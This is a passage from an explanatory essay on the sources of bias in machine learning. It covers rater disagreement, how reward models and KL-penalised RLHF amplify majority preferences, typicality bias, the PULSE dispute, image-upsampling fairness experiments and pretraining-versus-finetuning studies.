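A gap between dialects does not by itself prove that the raters were wrong, because the tweets might also differ in what they say. Sap and colleagues blame raters' insensitivity to differences in dialect. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and others asked politically and demographically diverse participants to rate posts containing anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as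 toxic. This makes the earlier explanation more plausible, because the posts alone cannot explain why ratings of the same kinds of posts vary with the raters' beliefs.

A majority vote can turn such differences into much larger ones. Suppose 70% of one group of potential raters, but only 20% of another, would rate a harmless comment in the dialect as toxic. A majority of five raters from the first group would label it toxic 84% of the time, compared with 6% for five raters from the second. The merged label looks equally objective in both cases. A developer who recruits whoever is available therefore makes a choice about values, probably without noticing. In a case study, *Annotators with Attitudes* found that the ratings of a popular system for detecting toxic language reflected only certain beliefs and perspectives.

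These findings complicate a simple version of the misreading claim. Nishant and colleagues expect people to supply the understanding of context that calculation lacks, but here people misread the context, and the models learned the misreading from their ratings. Sap and colleagues proposed "priming" raters to reduce the bias, by drawing their attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race before they judge it.

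### From comparisons to a score

For chatbots, the ratings are more often comparisons between two replies, and developers need to turn thousands of these choices into a score for every possible reply. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score *r*, called its reward, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)].

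The odds in favour of A are e^[r(A) − r(B)], so only the difference between the scores matters. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A's score is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The reward model learns these scores from the raters' choices. Its penalty for each comparison is −ln P(winner beats loser), the same logarithmic penalty as before. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the data are unlimited, the lowest penalty gives scores that reproduce the raters' choices exactly. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is this kind of post-training.) The reward model can therefore preserve a 60–40 split, unlike a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two well-known projects that used trained raters.

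However, the Bradley–Terry model treats the raters as one person whose choices vary. It does not distinguish between 100 people who each choose A 60% of the time and a population where 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. This difference does not affect the scores for a single pair of replies, but it can change which reply ranks first when there are more replies or when some people care much more than others.

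In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed how a reward model combines the preferences of raters who disagree. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each reply by the probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

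Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a rude comment, and there are three possible replies: remove it, keep it with a warning, or keep it as it is. Sixty percent of raters rank "remove" first, "warn" second and "keep" last. The other 40% rank "warn" first, "keep" second and "remove" last. "Remove" is preferred to each alternative by 60% of raters, so its average share is 0.6. "Warn" is preferred to "remove" by 40% and to "keep" by everyone, so its average share is 0.7. The reward model will therefore score "warn" highest, although most raters prefer "remove".

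That might be a sensible compromise. But if the developers had left "keep" out of the replies, "remove" would have won, even if nobody had changed their mind about removal or warnings. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also manipulate the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer "keep" to "warn", the average for "warn" would fall to 0.4 and "remove" would win.

Comparisons also record which reply people prefer but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% who don't need it and +20 to each of the 20% who do. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including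 it would do more good than harm. But users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

In this example, every rating counts equally and every rater may have answered honestly, yet poor students still lose information they need. This is close to what Feenberg calls formal bias. The problem arises partly because raters were asked to compare replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. If people had rated the value of each reply on a common scale, ordinary regression would have recovered the average. Comparisons do give the right order when the disagreement is only noise that affects all replies alike.

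To keep disagreement among raters visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply, for instance a mean and a variance, instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone, but only 53% for the two together. The drop showed that the combined ratings were based on conflicting criteria.

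They then used this information against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. One version of the new model did so for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for only 13.4% when it used the bottom of each reply's score range. Its accuracy at recognising helpful replies was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

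Judging replies by their worst scores won't suit every disagreement. In the Pell Grant example, students who do not need the information give it −1, its worst score, so a cautious chatbot would still leave it out. Even when developers can see that people disagree, they still have to decide whose objections should count.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

If developers then tuned the language model only to maximise its average reward, it would always give the reply with the highest score. A 51% to 49% preference would become 100% to 0% in its replies, just as the most accurate classifier labels every unclear picture of a kitchen "woman".

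Developers also worry that the model will find strange replies that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives reply y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

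J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and the number β sets how heavily it counts.

To find the best π, divide J by β and write r(y)/β as ln e^(r(y)/β). Everything then fits into one logarithm:

J/β = −Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to 1. Then

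J/β = ln Z − Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)].

Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is again a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So the best the model can do is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The tuned model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(reward/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that any reply the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. That probability can still be very close to zero.

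For two replies, the formula is easier to use as odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, e^[r(A) − r(B)] is the raters' odds in favour of A, so

tuned odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

Suppose raters prefer A by 60 to 40, and the reference model gives A with probability 0.8. The raters' odds are 1.5 and the reference odds are 4. With β = 1, the tuned odds are their product, 6, so the tuned model gives A with probability 6/7, or about 0.86. With β = 0.1, the raters' odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the tuned probability is over 0.99. The table shows how the result depends on both settings.

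| Reference probability of A | Tuned, β = 10 | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.996 |

In this table, only a reference probability of 0.5 with β = 1 returns the raters' 0.6. Other combinations could give 0.6 by coincidence, but only these settings reproduce every possible split. In practice, a reference model never assigns equal probability to all replies.

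Xiao and colleagues stress that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents human preferences completely. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove it. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but does not correct the target.

Taking logarithms makes the formula look familiar:

ln(tuned odds) = ln(reference odds) + (1/β) × ln(raters' odds).

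As in the earlier equation, the gap in the outputs equals *a* + *k* × the gap in the data. Here *a* comes from the reference model and *k* is 1/β, so a β below 1 amplifies the raters' preference. If the raters are evenly split, their term is zero and the tuned model still gives A with a probability of 0.8.

The model's bias in that case remains from pretraining, which is one way for bias to survive post-training. Someone who inspected only the ratings would find no bias in them and might wrongly conclude that the calculation had created it, as the misreading claim predicts. If the pretraining text and the raters both favour A by 60 to 40, training counts the same preference twice and, with β = 1, the model gives A 69% of the time.

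The amplification is better evidence that calculation can contribute a bias of its own. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and β = 0.1, a 60% preference in the ratings becomes a 98% preference in the trained model. Neither the ratings nor the pretraining text accounts for the difference, though a developer did choose the value of β.

Whether this is harmful depends on the purpose of the model. If 60% of users prefer A and everyone gets A, then 60% of them get the reply they like. If the model gives A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% do. A chatbot also shouldn't give the wrong answer to a sum because 40% of the raters did. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want the model's replies to match the split in preferences only where the reply depends on opinion or taste. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and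 a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80, and a model that exaggerates the majority would mislead it.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is the main cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single reply comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula partly supports both views. Without the penalty the model would give A every time, so the penalty does oppose that pressure. Compared with the raters' 60%, however, the penalty pulls the model towards whatever the reference model already favoured. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to the objective as a whole. They show that the reward, the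 reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target, which under common settings concentrates on few replies whichever algorithm is used. They propose rescaling the rewards so that all the high-scoring replies keep a substantial probability.

### Trying to match the raters

Xiao and colleagues proved that the tuned model matches the raters only if the penalty is replaced with a bonus of −ln π(y), apart from terms that don't affect the result. On average this bonus equals the entropy of the model's replies, so it rewards variety. The best π is then e^(r(y)) divided by the sum of e^r over all replies, which gives exactly 0.6 in the example.

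The new method did not work well on real language. Its bonus for variety encourages the model to produce meaningless strings of words, because these vastly outnumber meaningful ones. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when each word is fairly predictable from the words before it. For the small model OPT-1.3B, perplexity was 2,344 with the new method and about 7 with the standard one. Another model, Llama-2-7B, sometimes repeated the word "thank" over and over.

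The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to replies whose probability under the reference model met a threshold, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. The model's probabilities no longer affect the choice between plausible replies, but they still determine which replies count as plausible. The researchers admit that this test for natural text is somewhat arbitrary. It could also exclude an unusual but sensible opinion.

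To test the revised method, they generated pairs of replies and calculated the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of about 29% and 41%, but much of the mismatch remained. They devised this measure themselves, and it compares the language model with the reward model, not directly with people.

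The method had unwelcome side effects in the Llama test, where the average reply more than doubled in length and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The replies also became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method matched the reward model more closely and had started from a bonus for variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model was concentrating on replies above the probability threshold.

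In their comparison, the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two randomly chosen replies, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length causes this, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 0.5, a reply of 10 words is 1,024 times as likely as one of 20. Such a lopsided pair is weak evidence about opinions, since the same view can be put in a few words or many. The 0.8 in the worked example should therefore be read as the total probability of all the ways to express A.

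*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a paper from 2025, also blames the penalty for giving too much weight to majority opinions. Its remedy starts from the fact that the penalty combines two things, a bonus for variety and a bonus for resembling the reference model. Developers normally have to give both the same weight, β. If the variety bonus has weight τ and the resemblance bonus has weight λ, the same derivation as before gives

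π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/τ) × e^(r(y)/τ).

In the worked example, τ = 1 and λ = 0.5 reduce the reference odds from 4 to 2, so the tuned model gives A with a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.86. Setting λ to zero would lower the probability to 0.6 but also bring back the gibberish. The paper reports that models trained with separate weights produced more varied text and could represent a wider range of social viewpoints. Unlike storing every rater's answer, this approach leaves the ratings as they are and is meant to stop training from exaggerating them.

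### Do raters simply prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a different explanation for why chatbots keep giving the same replies, and it places the cause in the data. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour conventional replies even when an unusual one is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward as

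r(y) = true quality + α ln π_ref(y) + noise.

The probability π_ref(y) comes from a model that has only been pretrained, and measures how typical the text is. If α is positive, typical replies get higher scores than their quality justifies.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical reply got the higher rating for helpfulness more often than expected by chance. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. A reply one standard deviation more typical than average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than a reply one standard deviation less typical than average.

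They also tested five pretrained models on four datasets of preferences, one of which contained ratings by GPT-4 rather than people. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of comparisons. This evidence is weaker because it does not hold quality constant, and the models may give good replies a higher probability. The 6,874 pairs control for quality better, but only for correctness. A typical reply might still be clearer or better organised, so raters could reasonably call it more helpful.

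Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β).

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so training exaggerates the reference model's existing tendencies. Suppose A and B are equally good one-word replies and the reference model gives A with a probability of 0.8. With α = 0.57, raters will prefer A 69% of the time just because it is familiar. The tuned model will then give A 90% of the time if β = 1, and almost always if β = 0.1. The calculation is less certain for longer replies, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per word, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole reply.

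The two explanations are compatible, since typicality bias skews the ratings and the penalty then determines how much training exaggerates that skew. The term "perfect reward model" also has a slightly different meaning in each. Xiao and colleagues use it for a model that reproduces what people prefer. If people's preferences already include a taste for the familiar, the model will reproduce it too, and collecting more ratings will not help, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

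An experiment could separate their effects by changing the ratings and the objective independently. To remove typicality bias from the ratings, developers could use only pairs of replies to which the reference model gives equal probability, or subtract the α term from the reward. They could separately replace the standard penalty with Xiao and colleagues' bonus for variety. For two equally good replies, with a reference probability of 0.8, α = 0.57 and β = 1, the formulas predict the following probabilities of A.

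| Ratings | Standard penalty | Bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| With typicality bias | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Without typicality bias | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If correcting the ratings made most of the difference, the data would be the main cause, and if changing the objective did, the algorithm would be. Questions with equally good answers are the most useful test, because when raters are truly indifferent, the standard penalty leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged at any value of β, so any further narrowing must have another cause.

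*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports such narrowing in models asked to choose evenly between options, which gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces the problem to post-training on instructions. Typicality bias could be the cause, but so could a small error in the reward model. If one option's score is too high by 0.1 and β is 0.01, the error multiplies that option's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

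The stage at which the narrowing happens also helps identify its cause, because neither explanation applies before training on preferences begins. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which training on sample replies preserved the variety of a model's answers and training on preferences reduced it, which fits both explanations. It also cites a study that traced one model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can learn a habit like that directly from examples, without raters' tastes or a penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that in some families of models the largest loss of variety comes from training on sample replies, and that some models are more varied than the people they should resemble. No single cause is likely to explain all of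 these cases.

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the request can recover much of the lost variety. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, the replies were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as replies to direct requests. This shows that the tuned model still contains many of the alternatives, but not why it had stopped giving them, since the method should work whatever the cause.

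Asking for several answers may help more than asking for their probabilities. On Zhang and colleagues' measure of variety, jokes scored 30.0 when users asked for one at a time, 58.8 when they asked for five, and 62.5 when they asked for five with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Users also have to know that other answers exist before they think to ask for them. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant is unlikely to ask the chatbot for five kinds of financial aid.

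## Whether the data or the algorithm is the source

The question of whether a chatbot repeats itself because of the ratings or the objective is part of a broader disagreement about where biased outputs come from. The best-known public argument about it began in June 2020, when someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that turns blurred faces into sharp ones. The program produced a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

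Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on AI ethics, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), Gebru had said in a conference talk that many people now understood the need for more diverse datasets, but not the "social and structural problems". In one of Stinson's examples, many police forces have surveillance tools that use machine learning, while the communities they police do not, unless they build their own. Training such a tool on a perfectly balanced set of faces would not change who has it.

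LeCun replied that his comment had been about PULSE in particular, and listed five causes of bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the architecture of the model, the objective and the way people use the system. He still thought that data was the main cause in modern systems. He argued that older programs relied on features that engineers designed by hand, and the engineers' choices could favour some people over others. Modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels, so he considered the data the most likely source of bias. His preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training.

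The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the replies. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that equalising the categories is an algorithmic choice. Maxim Raginsky said that researchers normally explain learning by the interaction of architecture, data, training algorithm and objective, and asked why they should drop this view when the subject was bias. According to Synced, David Ha of Google added that researchers choose their methods by how well they score on standard tests. If those tests are biased, the chosen methods may suit biased data, and retraining them later on better data might not fix the problem.

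### Changing the data and the method separately

PULSE uses StyleGAN, a network that generates a realistic face from a list of numbers. Given a blurred picture, PULSE searches for a list of numbers that produces a face matching the picture when blurred. Many faces would match, and PULSE returns one of them.

After the dispute, the developers added a section on bias to their paper, *PULSE* (2020). They thought the bias might have come from StyleGAN, which was trained on the photographs, but suggested that their own search method could also be at fault. PULSE searches only the more typical lists of numbers, because these reliably produce good pictures. If StyleGAN could generate people of colour only from less typical lists, PULSE would tend to miss those lists.

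Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, used pictures of cats and dogs to test how much the search matters. They trained one generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and another on the reverse. Then they blurred new pictures and restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which draws a picture at random according to how probable it is given the blurred one. The table shows the mistakes for the least blurred pictures.

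| Training pictures | Method | Cats restored as dogs | Dogs restored as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% cats | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 80% cats | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% cats | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

The results fit LeCun's prediction about Senegal well. PULSE turned 81% of cats into dogs when the data was 20% cats, and 98% of dogs into cats when the proportions were reversed. But the method mattered too. With 20% cats in the data, posterior sampling got 56% of the cats wrong instead of 81%.

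Jalal and colleagues explain the difference with a calculation like the one about kitchens. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and a blurred picture is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that the picture shows a dog is still 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two-thirds. A method that maximises accuracy will therefore draw a dog, even though the picture looks more like a cat. Posterior sampling will draw a cat a third of the time. Sampling this way is somewhat less accurate. With the first generator, it made 129 mistakes in all, compared with 111 for PULSE.

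Posterior sampling isn't fair by every standard either. It makes similar numbers of mistakes about cats and dogs, so the smaller group still has a much higher error rate. Jalal and colleagues proved that if one group is a majority and can be mistaken for others in the blurred pictures, no method can both restore every group correctly at the same rate and keep the groups' overall proportions. Someone who demands an unbiased algorithm therefore has to say which of the two they want.

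In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues ran a similar test on human faces. They trained five restoration methods on FairFace, a collection with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial categories, and again on a subset in which more than 80% of the faces were labelled white. All the methods then restored the same 1,400 blurred faces, 200 from each category. The table gives the share of faces whose apparent race changed, and an unevenness score that is zero when this happens equally often in every category.

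| Method | Race changed, skewed data | Race changed, balanced data | Unevenness, skewed data | Unevenness, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fair-pSp, a version designed to be fairer | 46% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Balanced data made every method more even, as LeCun would expect. But DDRM improved enormously, while posterior sampling hardly changed because it was already fairly even. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of balance, because the balanced collection was also larger, with about 87,000 pictures compared with about 20,000 in the skewed one. The results also depend on a classifier that judged the race of the restored faces and sometimes makes mistakes.

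Laszkiewicz and colleagues also gave three of the methods pictures so blurred that they contained no information about race. When the methods were trained on the skewed data, almost all the faces they produced looked white. When PULSE was trained on the balanced data, it produced no white faces, and nearly all the faces looked Southeast Asian or Latino. This is good evidence that a method can add bias (*a* in the earlier equation) that was not in the data. However, it doesn't support Nishant and colleagues' explanation, because a blurred face contains no value judgements for a program to misread.

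### Unfair results from accurate data

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "algorithm". Stinson points out that calling an algorithm biased sounds absurd if the word means bare mathematics, but so does denying that it can be biased if the word means a whole automated system in use. Stinson uses a meaning between the two that is common in computer science, a set of rules for a particular task.

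In Toronto, the rule was to assign pupils to classes in alphabetical order by surname. The school boards' lists of surnames were accurate, so there were no errors in the data to correct. Random assignment would have spread the two-week delay across every ethnic group. Stinson therefore locates the bias in the rule. But hiring the teachers on time would have prevented the harm without changing the data or the rule.

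This case counts as bias only under some definitions. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, describe more than forty possible sources of bias, from the literature review to publication. They define bias as systematic error and exclude real differences between groups, even when the consequences are unfair. Since the boards sorted every surname correctly, their lists would contain no bias by this definition.

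Stinson's case from Britain involves a model that learned from data. In 2020 the government cancelled the A-level examinations, which decide university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers supplied grades, and an algorithm adjusted them to bring them into line with earlier years' results. The model weighted each school's past results heavily. If a school had never had a pupil with an A*, the highest grade, the model could not predict one. If a certain percentage of a school's pupils had usually failed, the model failed the pupils ranked in that bottom percentage. Stinson reports that grades fell on average at state schools in poor neighbourhoods and rose at private schools, and that some pupils dropped from an A* to a C.

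The records of past results were complete, and Stinson considers examination results arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The fault was in how the model used those results. Suppose that one in every hundred schools without a previous A* would have produced a single A* that year, and that each school had 20 candidates. A model that rules out the grade would be wrong for this reason about only one pupil in 2,000, but it would be certain to be wrong about that pupil. The rule predicts a school's results well but is a poor way to judge a person's achievement.

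One reason to blame the data is that the model lacked the most relevant kind, an examination paper from each pupil. With those papers, nobody would have needed the model. But the government could also have kept the same data and given more weight to the teachers' grades.

The third case is k-means, which sorts items into *k* clusters by choosing *k* centres that minimise the total squared distance between each item and its nearest centre. Stinson cites research by Ghadiri and colleagues showing that, with two centres, k-means may put both in a large, spread-out group even when there is a small group far away.

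Suppose a health service uses k-means to place two clinics on a long road, where 490 people live at kilometre 0, another 490 at kilometre 10, and 20 members of a minority at kilometre 30. The algorithm seeks to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and their nearest clinic. Clinics at kilometres 5 and 30 would give a sum of 980 × 5² = 24,500. Clinics at kilometres 0 and 10.8 give only about 7,700, so k-means selects those. The minority then has to travel about 19 kilometres, while everyone else travels less than one.

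The data here are complete and correct, and the method does not involve misinterpreting anyone. If the health service changed its objective to minimising the average squared distance of whichever group was worse off, the minority would get its own clinic. It would also get one under LeCun's remedy of equalising the groups, for instance by entering each member of the minority in the data 49 times. That remedy could be called a change to the data or to the algorithm, and the clinics would be in the same places either way.

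The original result is not obviously unfair, either. Giving the minority its own clinic would save 20 people 19 kilometres each but make 980 others travel 5 kilometres. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not. The objective commits the health service to one answer, usually without discussion.

Responsibility is a separate question, and here Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they don't know about a risk but should. Stinson thinks the Toronto boards may fall in a grey area, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the problem. Stinson calls two researchers negligent for training a model to recognise criminals by their faces, since they could easily have read why earlier attempts were discredited. A photo collection may have too few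 Black women because of who becomes a computer scientist and where, without any one researcher being at fault.

### Design choices as a remedy

Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model does more than reflect its dataset and that some designs cause less harm than others. In a sentence Stinson quotes, Hooker says that choices such as the architecture and the objective "express a preference for final model behavior". Machine learning researchers readily accept this about accuracy, and they try several designs because they expect them to behave differently.

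Hooker gives the length of training as one example, since it can affect accuracy for groups that are rare in the data. This fits the experiments by Hall and colleagues, where models learned the typical pictures before the exceptions. Another example is differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person. These techniques can make the model less accurate about people who resemble few others.

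Hooker makes the practical argument that changing a model can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's two conditions for correcting the data. The developers must know in advance which characteristics are connected with the harm, and have complete and reliable labels for them. The newspaper could hardly balance its 100,000 old comments between immigrants and other readers, because it doesn't know who wrote them.

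But the newspaper would still need some of this information to know whether a new design had helped. It could ask 2,000 readers about their background and compare the model's mistakes on their comments, which is much easier than labelling the whole archive. Hooker's argument is therefore strongest where developers can measure a bias on a small sample but cannot correct it throughout the data.

### Why every method needs assumptions

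There is also a more general argument that the data can never be the only source of a model's behaviour. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a program with no inductive bias could not go beyond the examples it had seen. In the earlier moderation example, all four ways of labelling two new kinds of comment "keep" or "remove" fit the moderators' decisions.

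The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, make the point more precise. Suppose all four assignments are equally likely to be the right one. Whatever a model predicts for the two new kinds, it will be right about both in one case, about one of them in two cases, and about neither in the last. On average it gets one of the two right, the same as tossing a coin. More generally, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its training data when the results are averaged over every possible pattern. A method can beat chance only if its assumptions suit the world it is used in.

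This refutes the literal claim that bias comes only from data, but it does not show that any model is unfair. Suppose the two new kinds of comment are immigrants' reports of being insulted and other readers' reports of being insulted. A model that must ignore who wrote a comment has an inductive bias, which rules out the two assignments that treat these kinds differently. An assumption can therefore prevent unequal treatment as well as cause it. But the model might still remove both kinds, and immigrants would then lose more comments because they report more insults.

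During the argument about PULSE, LeCun said that his comment had not been about inductive bias, and that choosing one general-purpose network over another would not make a system favour certain kinds of people. That is plausible if it means no network is biased about race before training. But once a network learns from data, the assumptions built into it affect which groups it works well for. Hall and colleagues found that adjusting weight decay changed how much a model amplified the same bias, and Subramonian and colleagues proved that a single shared model can widen a gap between groups of equal size.

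### Swapping the training data of language models

For language models, a related question is whether a bias comes from pretraining or from later training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the two using two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction sets that developers had used to train each one further. They trained each model on its own instruction set and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, which made twelve new models.

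They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. For example, they asked the model what percentage of a budget to allocate, and in another version they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic effect.

The 32 scores for a model make up a list of numbers, so the researchers could calculate how far apart any two models were. They compared groupings by the silhouette score. For each model, let *d* be its average distance to the others in its group and *e* its average distance to those in the other group. The score is

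(*e* − *d*) / (the larger of *d* and *e*),

averaged over all the models. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if the grouping means little. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instructions and 0.014 for random groups. Only the result for pretraining was statistically significant.

Pretraining clearly mattered more, but its silhouette score of 0.104 is not large. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining. When the researchers used scores for thousands of separate scenarios instead of 32 averages, the instructions also had a significant effect, with a silhouette score of 0.034 against 0.066 for pretraining.

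Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the biases and that instructions only modify them. Their figures suggest that pretraining determined the direction of two of the biases, but that these hardly appeared until the models had learned to follow instructions. One is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On the test of this bias that uses valid arguments, both models scored close to zero before any instruction training, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After training on their usual instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. On this test and a similar one about guaranteed gains, most models kept the direction associated with their pretraining even when the instructions were swapped between OLMo and T5.

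"Pretraining" here also covers more than data. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and objective. OLMo learned to predict the next piece of text, whereas T5 learned to fill in missing passages. Any of these differences could explain why the models fell into two groups. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike in design, so architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But those two models differ in other ways too. Isolating the effect of the data would require pretraining the same model on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. The 25 models that Yahia and colleagues examined come closer to this, and their stereotyping scores did vary with the text.

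Most of the 32 biases, such as anchoring, also have little to do with fairness.

### Blaming programmers or data

LeCun's list of causes did not include the people who write the software, but public discussion often blames them. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly 80% were taking an intensive university course, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths test results from the kind of information in a job application. The programs then made a total of 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 new people.

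The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

- One group received training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not a representative sample.
- Another received representative data.
- A third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting such samples.

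Because everyone in the data had taken the same test, the researchers could compare each prediction with the truth. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender.

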